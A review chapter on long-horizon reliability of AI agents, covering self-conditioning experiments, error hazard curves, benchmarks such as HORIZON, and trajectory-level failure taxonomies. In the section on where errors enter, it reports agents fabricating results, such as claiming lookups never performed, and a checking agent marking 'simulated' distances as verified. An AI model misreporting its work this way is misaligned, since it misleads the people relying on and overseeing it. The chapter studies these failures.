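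An agent may fail a long task more often because ordinary errors have more chances to occur, or because its own earlier actions have made the later work harder. To tell these apart, experiments need the comparison described in *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator measures success on each stage separately and uses the results to predict success on the whole task. Peng and colleagues call the logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate the horizon residual. If an agent completes each of 20 stages 99% of the time, it should complete all 20 in 82% of runs. If it manages only 60%, the residual is ln(0.82 / 0.60), or about 0.31. A positive residual means that the whole task is harder than the stage results predict, but it doesn't show why. The residual was negative for the task chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, which agents completed more often than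 their results on single tasks predicted.

### Running sums with the plan supplied

An agent can fail because it made a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only the third kind of failure is possible, because the model is given all the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge is a dictionary, provided at the start, that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan is a sequence of these words, provided one or more per turn. In each turn, the model has to look up the words' numbers, add them to a running total and report the new total.

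A step counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. One early error therefore doesn't make every later step count as wrong, and the score measures how often the model makes new errors at each point in the run.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models with one word per turn. The models were Qwen3 in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemma3 from 4 to 27 billion, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Five of the seven were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain an error. Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on.

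To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, at an error rate they chose, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, most of the models were less accurate than on the first turn, which suggests that a longer context lowers accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Because the researchers set the error rate, this further fall can't be explained by some runs being harder than others.

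Larger models completed many more turns, although the task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary provided. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100, so increasing model size largely prevented the loss of accuracy over long contexts. It did not reduce self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the context. Sinha and colleagues suggest that both results come from the same skill, since larger models are better at continuing a text consistently, even when the text is full of mistakes.

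Qwen3 models did not self-condition when their reasoning mode was switched on. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train this mode by rewarding correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when they were only prompted to think step by step.

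Reasoning also increased the number of steps that a model could perform in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not go beyond six. With it, the results were:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Average error rate this implies |
|---|---|---|
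| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 10,000 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A model could in theory add a list of numbers all at once instead of one at a time, so these counts may not measure sequential work. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Models without reasoning could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

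### Which part of the step goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues found that models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Accuracy slowly declined when the models had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and combining the running total with lookups was harder still. The models' weakness was carrying a changing value forward while doing something else, and testing each skill separately would not reveal this.

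Taking the most common of many answers at each turn helped Gemma3-12B only marginally, even though generating them used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would. If the errors had been independent slips, voting should have removed most of them, so the model was probably repeating the same error from the same context.

Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results. It helped Gemma3 in the early turns but filled its context sooner, and Qwen3's reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, presumably because the context then contained fewer of its own mistakes.

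This fix is safe for a running sum, where the latest total contains everything the model needs, but it may fail on other tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* compared agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps with an ordinary context, a compressed one, and one padded with extra text. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the ordinary context and by half with the compressed one, probably because compression removed information that the agents needed later. Padding lowered success at every length but did not make the decline steeper, so the number of dependent steps seems to matter more than the amount of text. Both studies found that something other than context length makes long runs fail, but their results conflict on the remedy.

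How the work is divided into turns also affects performance. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse if they spread the steps over many turns with few steps each. Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many steps per turn. Even in this simple experiment, the number of steps alone doesn't fully describe how long a task is for a model.

### A sharp drop on repetitive tasks

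*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used three tasks to test whether a model's success rate declines exponentially with *N* when it repeats one operation *N* times in a single answer. In the letter replacement task, the model moves each letter of a string one place along the alphabet. In the addition task, it adds two *N*-digit numbers. In the hardest task, it multiplies two strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics. It does this position by position, using a small multiplication table, and also keeps track of an overall factor (1, −1, *i* or −*i*). The models had no calculator or other tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right.

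Success stayed high for short strings and then dropped sharply. The length at which it passed 50% ranged from 7 to 344, depending on the model and the task:

| Model | Letter replacement (13-letter alphabet) | Addition | Pauli strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 | not tested |
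| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

A model's limit on one operation is a poor predictor of its limit on another. Grok 4 handled longer strings of letters than Claude 4 Sonnet, but Claude 4 Sonnet could add numbers more than three times as long as Grok 4 could. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with 80% success in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but failed half the time at replacing 167 letters. Part of that gap may arise because models read text in chunks of several letters, which can make individual letters harder to work with. Sinha and colleagues chose their words and numbers to minimise this difficulty.

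A constant error rate per symbol can't explain how abrupt the drop was. It would make the range of lengths over which success falls from 80% to 20% exactly twice the 50% length. The measured ranges were between 0.61 and 1.55 times that length. Hou and colleagues rejected a constant rate for all 19 combinations of model and task, and fitted a curve in which the error rate grows with the length of the string:

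success = exp(−*e* · *N* · *a*^(*N*−1))

Here *e* is the error rate per symbol in the shortest strings, and *a* is the factor by which that rate grows with each added symbol. When *a* is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary exponential. The fitted values of *a* ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even when *a* is 1.01, the error rate per symbol is 2.7 times as high in a string of 100 symbols as in a string of one.

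Other two-parameter curves fitted about as well. A stretched exponential, the same formula as the Weibull curve Hamilton fitted to METR's data, fitted best on 14 of the 19 combinations. Hamilton's fits had a shape parameter below 1, while the steeper-than-exponential drop here requires one above 1. We would expect this difference if a mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens METR's curves, since each of these experiments uses only one kind of problem.

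Hou and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the physics of magnets. In their model, the prompt pushes every symbol towards being correct, while the symbols in each pair also affect each other's correctness in a random direction. The push from the prompt grows in proportion to *N*, but the number of pairs grows roughly with *N*², so past a certain length the interference between symbols overcomes the push. The model gives a curve of the right general shape, but it assumes that the interference stays equally strong for every pair however long the string is. When Hou and colleagues weakened it with length, as physicists usually do, the drop disappeared. They regard the actual mechanism as unknown.

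Gemini 2.5 Pro could multiply longer Pauli strings when it split them into parts and joined the results. The length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and to 155 with three. Splitting would have made no difference if errors occurred at a constant rate. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit of splitting because it often made errors when joining correct parts.

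This experiment scored only whole answers, so it can't show where in a string the errors occurred. Errors may have become more likely later in a string, or they may have been more likely throughout a long string, starting with the first symbol. The researchers also put ten problems in each prompt, so a model working on 100-letter strings had to produce 1,000 letters in one reply.

### Three skills in one ledger

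*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored different parts of the same step separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code in capital letters, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier in the ledger, it had to report a duplicate instead of the code and the sum. Repeated codes came 5, 40, 150 or 300 records after their first appearance. The model's own answers, right or wrong, stayed in its context.

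Over 20 runs, the three skills behaved differently. The hazard rate for failing to recognize duplicates was 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps and 1.1% after that. Errors in copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step, although the data don't rule out a doubling. The model never lost count in 8,000 steps. A second set of 20 runs on another machine gave much the same results. A test that scored only complete success would have shown a single rising hazard rate, without separating the three skills.

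The hazard for duplicates rose because the later steps were harder. The model missed about 6% of repeats at distances of 5 and 40 in the first half of the ledger and 4% in the second, so it hadn't become worse at catching them. But repeats at distances of 150 and 300 could only occur late, and the model missed 25% of those at 150 and 10% of those at 300. It also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first 200 steps of all the runs combined and 39 times in the last 200, when it had many more codes to confuse them with.

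Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the context, the hazard still rose from about 0.1% to 1.3%. Only five errors remained in the second half, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that long tasks can become riskier even for an agent that has made no mistakes, because the agent has more to keep track of as the work goes on.

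The model had counted perfectly, but it lost count in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The text had no clear effect on copying or adding. Giving the model a list of the codes already seen made it better at spotting duplicates, but it again lost count in all 20 runs. Giving an agent useful notes may therefore improve one skill and damage another.

When Serval changed one of the model's answers so that the count was ten too high, the model in all 20 runs continued from the wrong number without correcting it. It still added one correctly each time, so Sinha and colleagues' scoring would have counted these later steps as correct. When Serval gave the correct count before every record, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

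These reminders also kept the model from losing count when the irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, it lost count in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. Neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. The model returned to the right count for at least five steps in eight of 15 runs, but lost it again in four of those eight. The reminders came from a program that always had the right answer, and an agent on a real task seldom has such a source.

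### Longer tasks in four settings

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled experiments that lengthen tasks that look more like real work. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. The paper measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted steps don't add to it.

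*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent can't skip. For example, before making a log file writable, the agent must make it read-only and check that this worked. Breadth extension joins independent tasks into one job, such as finding the total of a cancelled order and adding a product to a wish list. According to the paper's project page, the operating-system and database tasks used depth extension with up to eight levels, while the web and robot tasks used breadth extension with up to four levels for web and five for robot tasks.

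Wang, Bai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, running each setting three times. In every domain, success held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The web agents broke down after very few extensions, while the operating-system and database agents kept moderate success rates until later levels. The robot tasks had the steepest decline. GPT-5 models succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew. Claude 4's success rates were 96%, 26%, 11% and 4%.

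Ordinary compounding can't explain the robot results, since five independent subtasks at the starting success rates would still give 68% success for the GPT-5 models and 83% for Claude 4. But the results provide little evidence about hazard during a run, because the agent wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out and could not observe or correct anything along the way. The typical error was a flaw in the plan, such as reaching for a second cube with a hand that was still holding the first.

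The breaking points in different domains are also hard to compare. One extra level adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, but a whole new task to a web job. Web agents may have broken down at a lower level partly because each level added more work. In addition, Wang, Bai and colleagues built the web and operating-system tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which makes the starting point look too high and the first drop too steep.

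### Planning and memory failures in HORIZON

Wang, Bai and colleagues collected 3,132 trajectories, of which 1,995 were failures. A language model judge assigned each failure to one of seven categories. To check the categories, two experts labelled the same 40 failures. Their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa (unrelated to the curve shape κ), where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with one human rater, also on 40 failures, was 0.84. Oddly, this is higher than the agreement between the two experts, but with so few cases it may only mean that the judge and that rater had similar labelling habits.

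Planning errors were the largest category for both models:

| Failure type | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning errors | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Memory limits | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Failure to handle or notice changes in the environment | Not given overall | 32.5% |
| Misunderstood or unclear instructions | Not given overall | 16.5% |

Planning errors made up 95% of the robot failures and 37% of the operating-system failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that failures shift towards planning and memory as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone won't fix this. Their breakdown supports only part of that conclusion, because it divides failures by domain and model, not by task length. It shows that planning errors are common in HORIZON, but not that they become more common in its longer tasks. Memory limits were almost absent in Claude 4 Sonnet, which suggests that a different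 model can remove much of that problem.

The judge assigned only 0.1% of operating-system failures, and none elsewhere, to the category for errors that build on earlier errors. This is weak evidence against self-conditioning because the judge had to choose one main cause and name the step where the failure first occurred. If a bad plan led to ten further mistakes, the judge would probably record a planning error.

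### Rising hazard and sudden drops

The clearest evidence that the hazard rises during a task comes from Sinha and colleagues, because every step in their task is equally hard and they measured accuracy at each one. Serval also observed a rising hazard, but only for duplicate recognition, where the later steps were harder. Hou and colleagues showed that the risk per symbol is higher in longer tasks, but not at what point in the task it arises. HORIZON's sharp drops could come from a rising hazard, from conflicts between subtasks, or from plans that become too complicated to get right in advance.

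A sudden drop in success as tasks get longer often reflects a rising hazard, meaning that the risk of failure at each step increases as the task goes on. With a rising hazard, an agent will complete nearly all tasks up to some length and few tasks much longer than that. METR's success curves have no such drop, which is unsurprising because its tasks vary in difficulty.

These results fit Zhao's estimate of a within-task shape above 1 for leading models, but self-conditioning probably doesn't explain that estimate. Zhao's five models, which include o3 and GPT-5, all reason before they answer, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3. The estimate could instead reflect a growing burden on memory, of the kind Serval observed, or longer tasks could be harder from the start.

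### What newer models have overtaken

Several of the lowest figures don't reflect how people use AI now. The 15-turn limit applied to Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, while leading agents now reason as they work. The strongest model in HORIZON was Claude 4 Sonnet, and METR has since estimated time horizons of half a day or more for its successors. Hou and colleagues also tested models from 2025, and their results already ranged from 10 letters for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 167 for GPT-5.

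A model much smaller than today's leading ones can also carry exact values through a long calculation. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5 fingerprints through 196 dependent tool calls, passing four large numbers from each call to the next. One wrong digit makes the result wrong, so at 99% accuracy per call, about 14% of runs would succeed. The model got 21 of 34 completed runs exactly right, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 sessions produced no answer, some because the researchers stopped them during development. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, or about 99.2% accuracy per call.

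The model succeeded only when its reasoning from earlier turns stayed in its context. Moving the same words into its visible messages didn't help, and the model usually broke down within 12 to 24 calls. Qwen3's reasoning models did well with their old reasoning deleted, so whether to keep it seems to depend on how developers trained the model. In seven long runs, the model made the same jump from round 39 of the calculation to round 48, a pattern that independent errors at each step would not produce.

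Current models still do worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. Claude Fable 5.1's scores dropped sharply at around five steps. Inside Claude Code, a scaffold for programming, its scores declined more gradually, as did GPT-6 Astra's, but at 13 steps both had about a fifth of their scores on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra held up best inside Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold. The benchmark groups different scenes by number of steps instead of lengthening the same scene, so the longer ones may also be harder in other ways. But the comparison between scaffolds uses the same scenes, and it shows that the software around a model can change how quickly its performance declines.

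### From artificial tasks to real ones

Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. It may not be necessary, because an agent with access to a computer would write a short program to add up 2,000 numbers, and the program wouldn't self-condition. The experiments apply most directly to work that an agent can't hand over to a program, such as remembering what a user has asked for or which fixes it has already tried.

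Real tasks also offer more chances to recover from mistakes. A programming mistake often produces an error message, whereas a wrong running total looks just like a right one. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as successful only up to its first wrong total, so their task lengths include no benefit from correcting errors. But an error in real work can do more than set a bad example in the context. It may delete a file or send a message to the wrong person, which makes every later step harder.

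Self-conditioning may also occur outside controlled experiments. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that deciding which steps were correct is subjective.

The most serious limitation is that identical steps leave out much of what makes real work long. A month of software development involves interdependent decisions that nobody could list in advance. An experiment that supplies the plan can't measure whether an agent would have chosen a good one, and HORIZON's results suggest that many agents fail at planning. HORIZON's operating-system tasks come closest to the nested versions Zhao proposed, since each longer task adds steps to a shorter one. But the benchmark scores only the final result, so it can't show whether an agent's later steps fail more often than its earlier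 ones.

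## What the records of failed runs show

Researchers study how agents fail at more varied work by reading trajectories, the full records of what an agent did and saw in each run. A trajectory can show when the run went wrong, whether the agent noticed, and what it did next.

### How researchers analyse a trajectory

Annotators label each step of a run as correct or wrong, where a step is one round of reasoning, action and result. They then find the first wrong step and decide whether each later wrong step is a new mistake, called a root fault, or a consequence of an earlier mistake. Finally, they assign each mistake to a category, such as a false assumption or a malformed command.

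*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why these stages matter. An agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page competently but in the wrong folder. The first sign of the root fault at step 2 came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

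Because such labels involve judgment, two people usually label the same runs independently and report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reading thousands of long runs by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often check a model judge against human labels and then use it to label the rest. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 200 failed runs for 12 kinds of failure. Their kappa was 0.66, and a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge had a kappa of 0.51 with the final human labels. The judge then labelled 6,028 runs. For six of the 12 kinds, agreement was below 0.5, and the researchers merged these into "others".

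### METR's hand-sorted failures

Kwa and colleagues made an early comparison of this sort in METR's 2025 paper. They manually assigned one category to each of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model.

| Failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
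| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often repeated the same failing command, while o1 seldom did. If both models were equally prone to this, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 400 samples. Kwa and colleagues took the difference as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. Contractors who read every run in five groups of tasks had the same impression.

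The table doesn't show that o1 gave up more readily than GPT-4, because when repeated actions account for a smaller share of failures, the other categories must account for a larger one. Without the runs with repeated actions, early abandonment accounts for 42% of GPT-4's failures and 53% of o1's, a small difference in samples of this size. The failures also came from different tasks, since o1 solved many that GPT-4 could not. METR had also given o1 a different scaffold, because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment, so some of the improvement may have come from the scaffold.

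### A taxonomy of 6,967 mistakes

The most detailed study of this kind is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, which Salman Rahman and colleagues published in September 2026. They analysed 2,518 runs. Agents worked in a Linux terminal in 1,851 runs, which they call computer use, tried to fix real software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The terminal and software runs came mainly from five 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

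A step counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Agreement between two annotators was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake.

Rahman and colleagues listed 88 categories of mistakes, grouped into ten families, before the sorting began, and 78 of the categories occurred. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the categories. Its agreement with a second Gemini model was 0.66 on the family and 0.64 on whether a mistake was a root fault, but only 0.30 on the exact category, so the researchers based their conclusions on the families. Even the agreement on families may reflect misjudgments that the two Gemini models share.

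| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as invalid or repeated commands | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Judging its own progress | 4.3% | 19% |
| Five smaller families | 8.9% | 57% |

Most bad commands resulted from an earlier mistake. Reasoning and planning errors were the root fault in 46% of failed runs, though they made up only 35% of all mistakes. But bad commands were so common that they still accounted for about a third of root faults, so an agent with perfect plans would still make many new errors.

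Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% of those runs they never acknowledged the first mistake. Without an error message to prompt them, they caught it about one time in seven. After a mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks, compared with 19% of terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this gap to the tests and error reports in software work, which reveal a mistake and later confirm the fix.

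The researchers attribute failures on long tasks mostly to uncaught mistakes, but their data suggest that catching the first mistake is not enough. Within each type of work, the success rate of runs in which the agent noticed its first mistake was within two percentage points of the rate for runs in which it didn't. Agents may notice serious mistakes more easily than harmless ones, which would hide some of the benefit of noticing.

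About 43% of failed runs had no turning point, because annotators had marked every step correct. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. Annotators may also have missed some errors, or some tasks may have been faulty. When Shi and colleagues audited the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. In one rejected task, the scoring program required exact log messages that were not in the instructions.

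The paper reports that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, but runs with no labelled mistake raise this figure. Roughly half of the failed runs contained no labelled mistake, so their last step was bound to look correct. Among the rest, about seven in ten ended on a step that looked correct.

### The step labels as a two-state chain

Models were more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. In software work, 40.4% of the steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of the steps after a correct one. On terminal tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

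We can treat these rates as a Markov chain with two states, correct and wrong. In the software version, a run that starts correctly has a probability of 0.97ⁿ of getting through the next *n* steps without an error. About 22% of runs would pass 50 steps this way, and about 5% would pass 100. After a wrong step, the chance that the next one is correct is 59.6%, so a streak of errors lasts 1.7 steps on average. In the long run, the share of wrong steps is

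0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596) = 4.8%

The actual share was close to that, at 737 of 17,117 software steps, or 4.3%.

The chain is worse at predicting how many runs contain no errors. At the average length of about 30 steps, it predicts 40% for software and 18% for terminal tasks, but the real figures were 54% and 55%. Some of the gap arises because runs vary in length and short runs often contain no errors. Length can't explain the whole gap on terminal tasks, so errors must be concentrated in certain runs, probably those with harder tasks or weaker models. A wrong step therefore suggests that the run is prone to errors, and part of the jump from 5.3% to 58.1% would appear even if no error ever caused another. Similarly, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

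An agent can take a correct step after a wrong one without undoing the error. Annotators judge each step by the situation the agent is in, so a well-written page in the wrong folder can count as correct. On terminal tasks, an agent would make ten wrong steps in a row less than 1% of the time, so nearly every run soon returns to correct steps. If agents fixed the error each time this happened, they would have rescued almost all of these runs, but they rescued 19%. The 59.6% in the software chain is therefore not a recovery rate, and using it as one in the recovery formula would make agents look far more reliable than they are.

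### Where errors enter

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tried to trace each failure to its origin. They analysed 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents with different roles work together, mostly on research questions. One instance of Claude read each record and noted where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and how the agents responded. The researchers do not report having human annotators check these notes.

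The error that led to a failure typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible, on average, after another two-thirds of the run. Of the failures, 42% began when the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. Another 26% began when it fabricated something, such as reporting a lookup it never performed, and 11% began when it misread or dropped an observation.

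In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the error. The new plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

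This last result is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures. If a response had worked, the run would usually have passed and been left out. Zhao, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by including 610 successful runs alongside 1,184 failures, all on 89 terminal tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before the point of no return. Part of this gap comes from the method, because annotators used the rest of the run to decide where that point was. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. In the most wasteful failed runs, the agent detected a problem but kept trying to fix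 the wrong thing.

Explicit feedback also mattered in *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world. Most agents eventually got past explicit errors, though often after many attempts. They did worse when nothing prompted them, and tended to leave out the small final steps of a long procedure even when they had read the instructions for those steps.

### Which safeguards could reach an error

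Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of the errors. Fixing the task's requirements at the start could have caught 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them could have caught 43%. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the error. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the figures indicate which ones are worth testing but don't measure how well they work.

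Some failures were not caused by an agent's decisions. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the run. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The researchers found these cases with a text search of the logs, so the counts don't depend on Claude's interpretation of them.

### Required and realised length

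Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's required length, the work needed to complete it, from a run's realised length, which also includes retries, detours and waiting.

Comparing the lengths of successful and failed runs can therefore be misleading. Across a whole benchmark, failed runs tend to be longer because hard tasks lengthen every agent's runs. This makes length look like a cause of failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. On the same task, successful runs tended to be longer, and the more successful agents spent more of their steps checking their work.

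Giving an agent more steps helps only up to a point. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps that coding agents could take. GPT-5 solved 39% of tasks within 10 steps and 47% within 40, and gained nothing from a limit of 150 or more. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 13% within 10 steps, 38% within 40, and 42% with the limit of 150 or more. Most of the remaining failures were therefore not caused by running out of steps.

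### The "no-recovery bottleneck"

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for solving two puzzles and made every move in a separate model call, which saw only the current position. A wrong move was permanent because no later call had any record of it. The paper calls this a "no-recovery bottleneck", which is a much narrower claim than that agents can't recover from errors.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, models rarely made errors on any move, and taking a majority vote among several answers removed most of those errors. In Checkers Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most moves but failed a few moves more than half the time. Voting doesn't help on those moves because most of the answers are wrong. Different models failed on different moves, so the difficulty didn't come from the puzzle alone.

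Pushkin and Abbé then let models look eight moves ahead and compared predictions made from neighbouring positions. This let o4-mini solve puzzles of 195 moves, while isolated calls failed on puzzles longer than 143 moves. The bottleneck came from removing the model's memory, whereas ordinary agents keep a record of their work and receive error messages. The experiment still shows that a few hard steps can decide the outcome of a long task.

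### Does locating the error help?

If an unnoticed first mistake ruins many runs, finding it should help. Rahman and colleagues tested whether six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could do this. None identified the exact first mistake in more than 27% of faulty software runs or 32% of faulty terminal runs. They then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on human-checked labels, and it located mistakes better than the large models did.

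They used Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight of its 89 tasks. For the first two benchmarks, the middle column is Claude Opus 4.6's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8% on the software tasks in one attempt, so the gain over the best single agent on those tasks is 1.2 points. Scout also ranked the attempts by how likely each was to be correct overall. The results show that a small verifier can pick out good runs, but they don't show that finding the first mistake fixed a bad one.

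Li and colleagues came closer to testing that. They gave agents a diagnosis of their own failed runs and let them try again with the same budget, and success rates rose for every model. Some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without a diagnosis, so the fair comparison is with plain reruns. *Beyond Memory* (2026) used a better control, giving agents that were stuck in a wrong belief either a general prompt to recover or instructions suited to the way they were stuck. The specific instructions worked better on all four benchmarks.

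### Hindsight in naming a first error

Whether a failed run has a decisive error depends partly on what annotators are told to look for. Zhao, Li and colleagues found a decisive error in every one of their 1,184 failed runs, while Rahman and colleagues found no wrong step in 43% of theirs, though both groups drew heavily on the runs collected for *CodeTracer*. In the first study, annotators looked back over the whole run for the error that determined its outcome. The second study counted a step as wrong only if the agent could have known better at the time. A choice that ruined the run because the agent lacked some piece of knowledge would therefore not count as wrong if it was reasonable on the evidence the agent had.

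Even the second study may be somewhat affected by hindsight, because its authors checked their step labels against existing datasets, including that of Li and colleagues. The annotators of that dataset had the correct solution and worked backwards from the failed test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to it. This method is good at finding chains of mistakes that end in failure, but it may make wrong steps appear to follow one another more often than they would to someone reading forwards without knowing the outcome.

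Catching the first mistake in time is much harder than finding it afterwards. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run could no longer be saved. It recognised at most 29% of the lost runs, and in fewer than 9% it did so before the point of no return. The median gap between the decisive error and that point was one step.

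Some runs may fail without a first mistake that could be caught. Wilson Lee's *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. Failed runs gradually moved away from the approach that successful runs shared, and a single early error did not explain the change. Comparing runs of the same task removes differences in task difficulty, which most trajectory studies can't do, but the conclusion depends on the differences between runs being random.

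Intervening on a suspected cause of failure gives stronger evidence than reading the records can. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on computer-security tasks, the records suggested that Gemini 2.5 Flash was getting stuck while working out how to communicate with a system. The researchers tested this by intervening on that obstacle and found that it did contribute to the failures.

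### Categories that differ between studies

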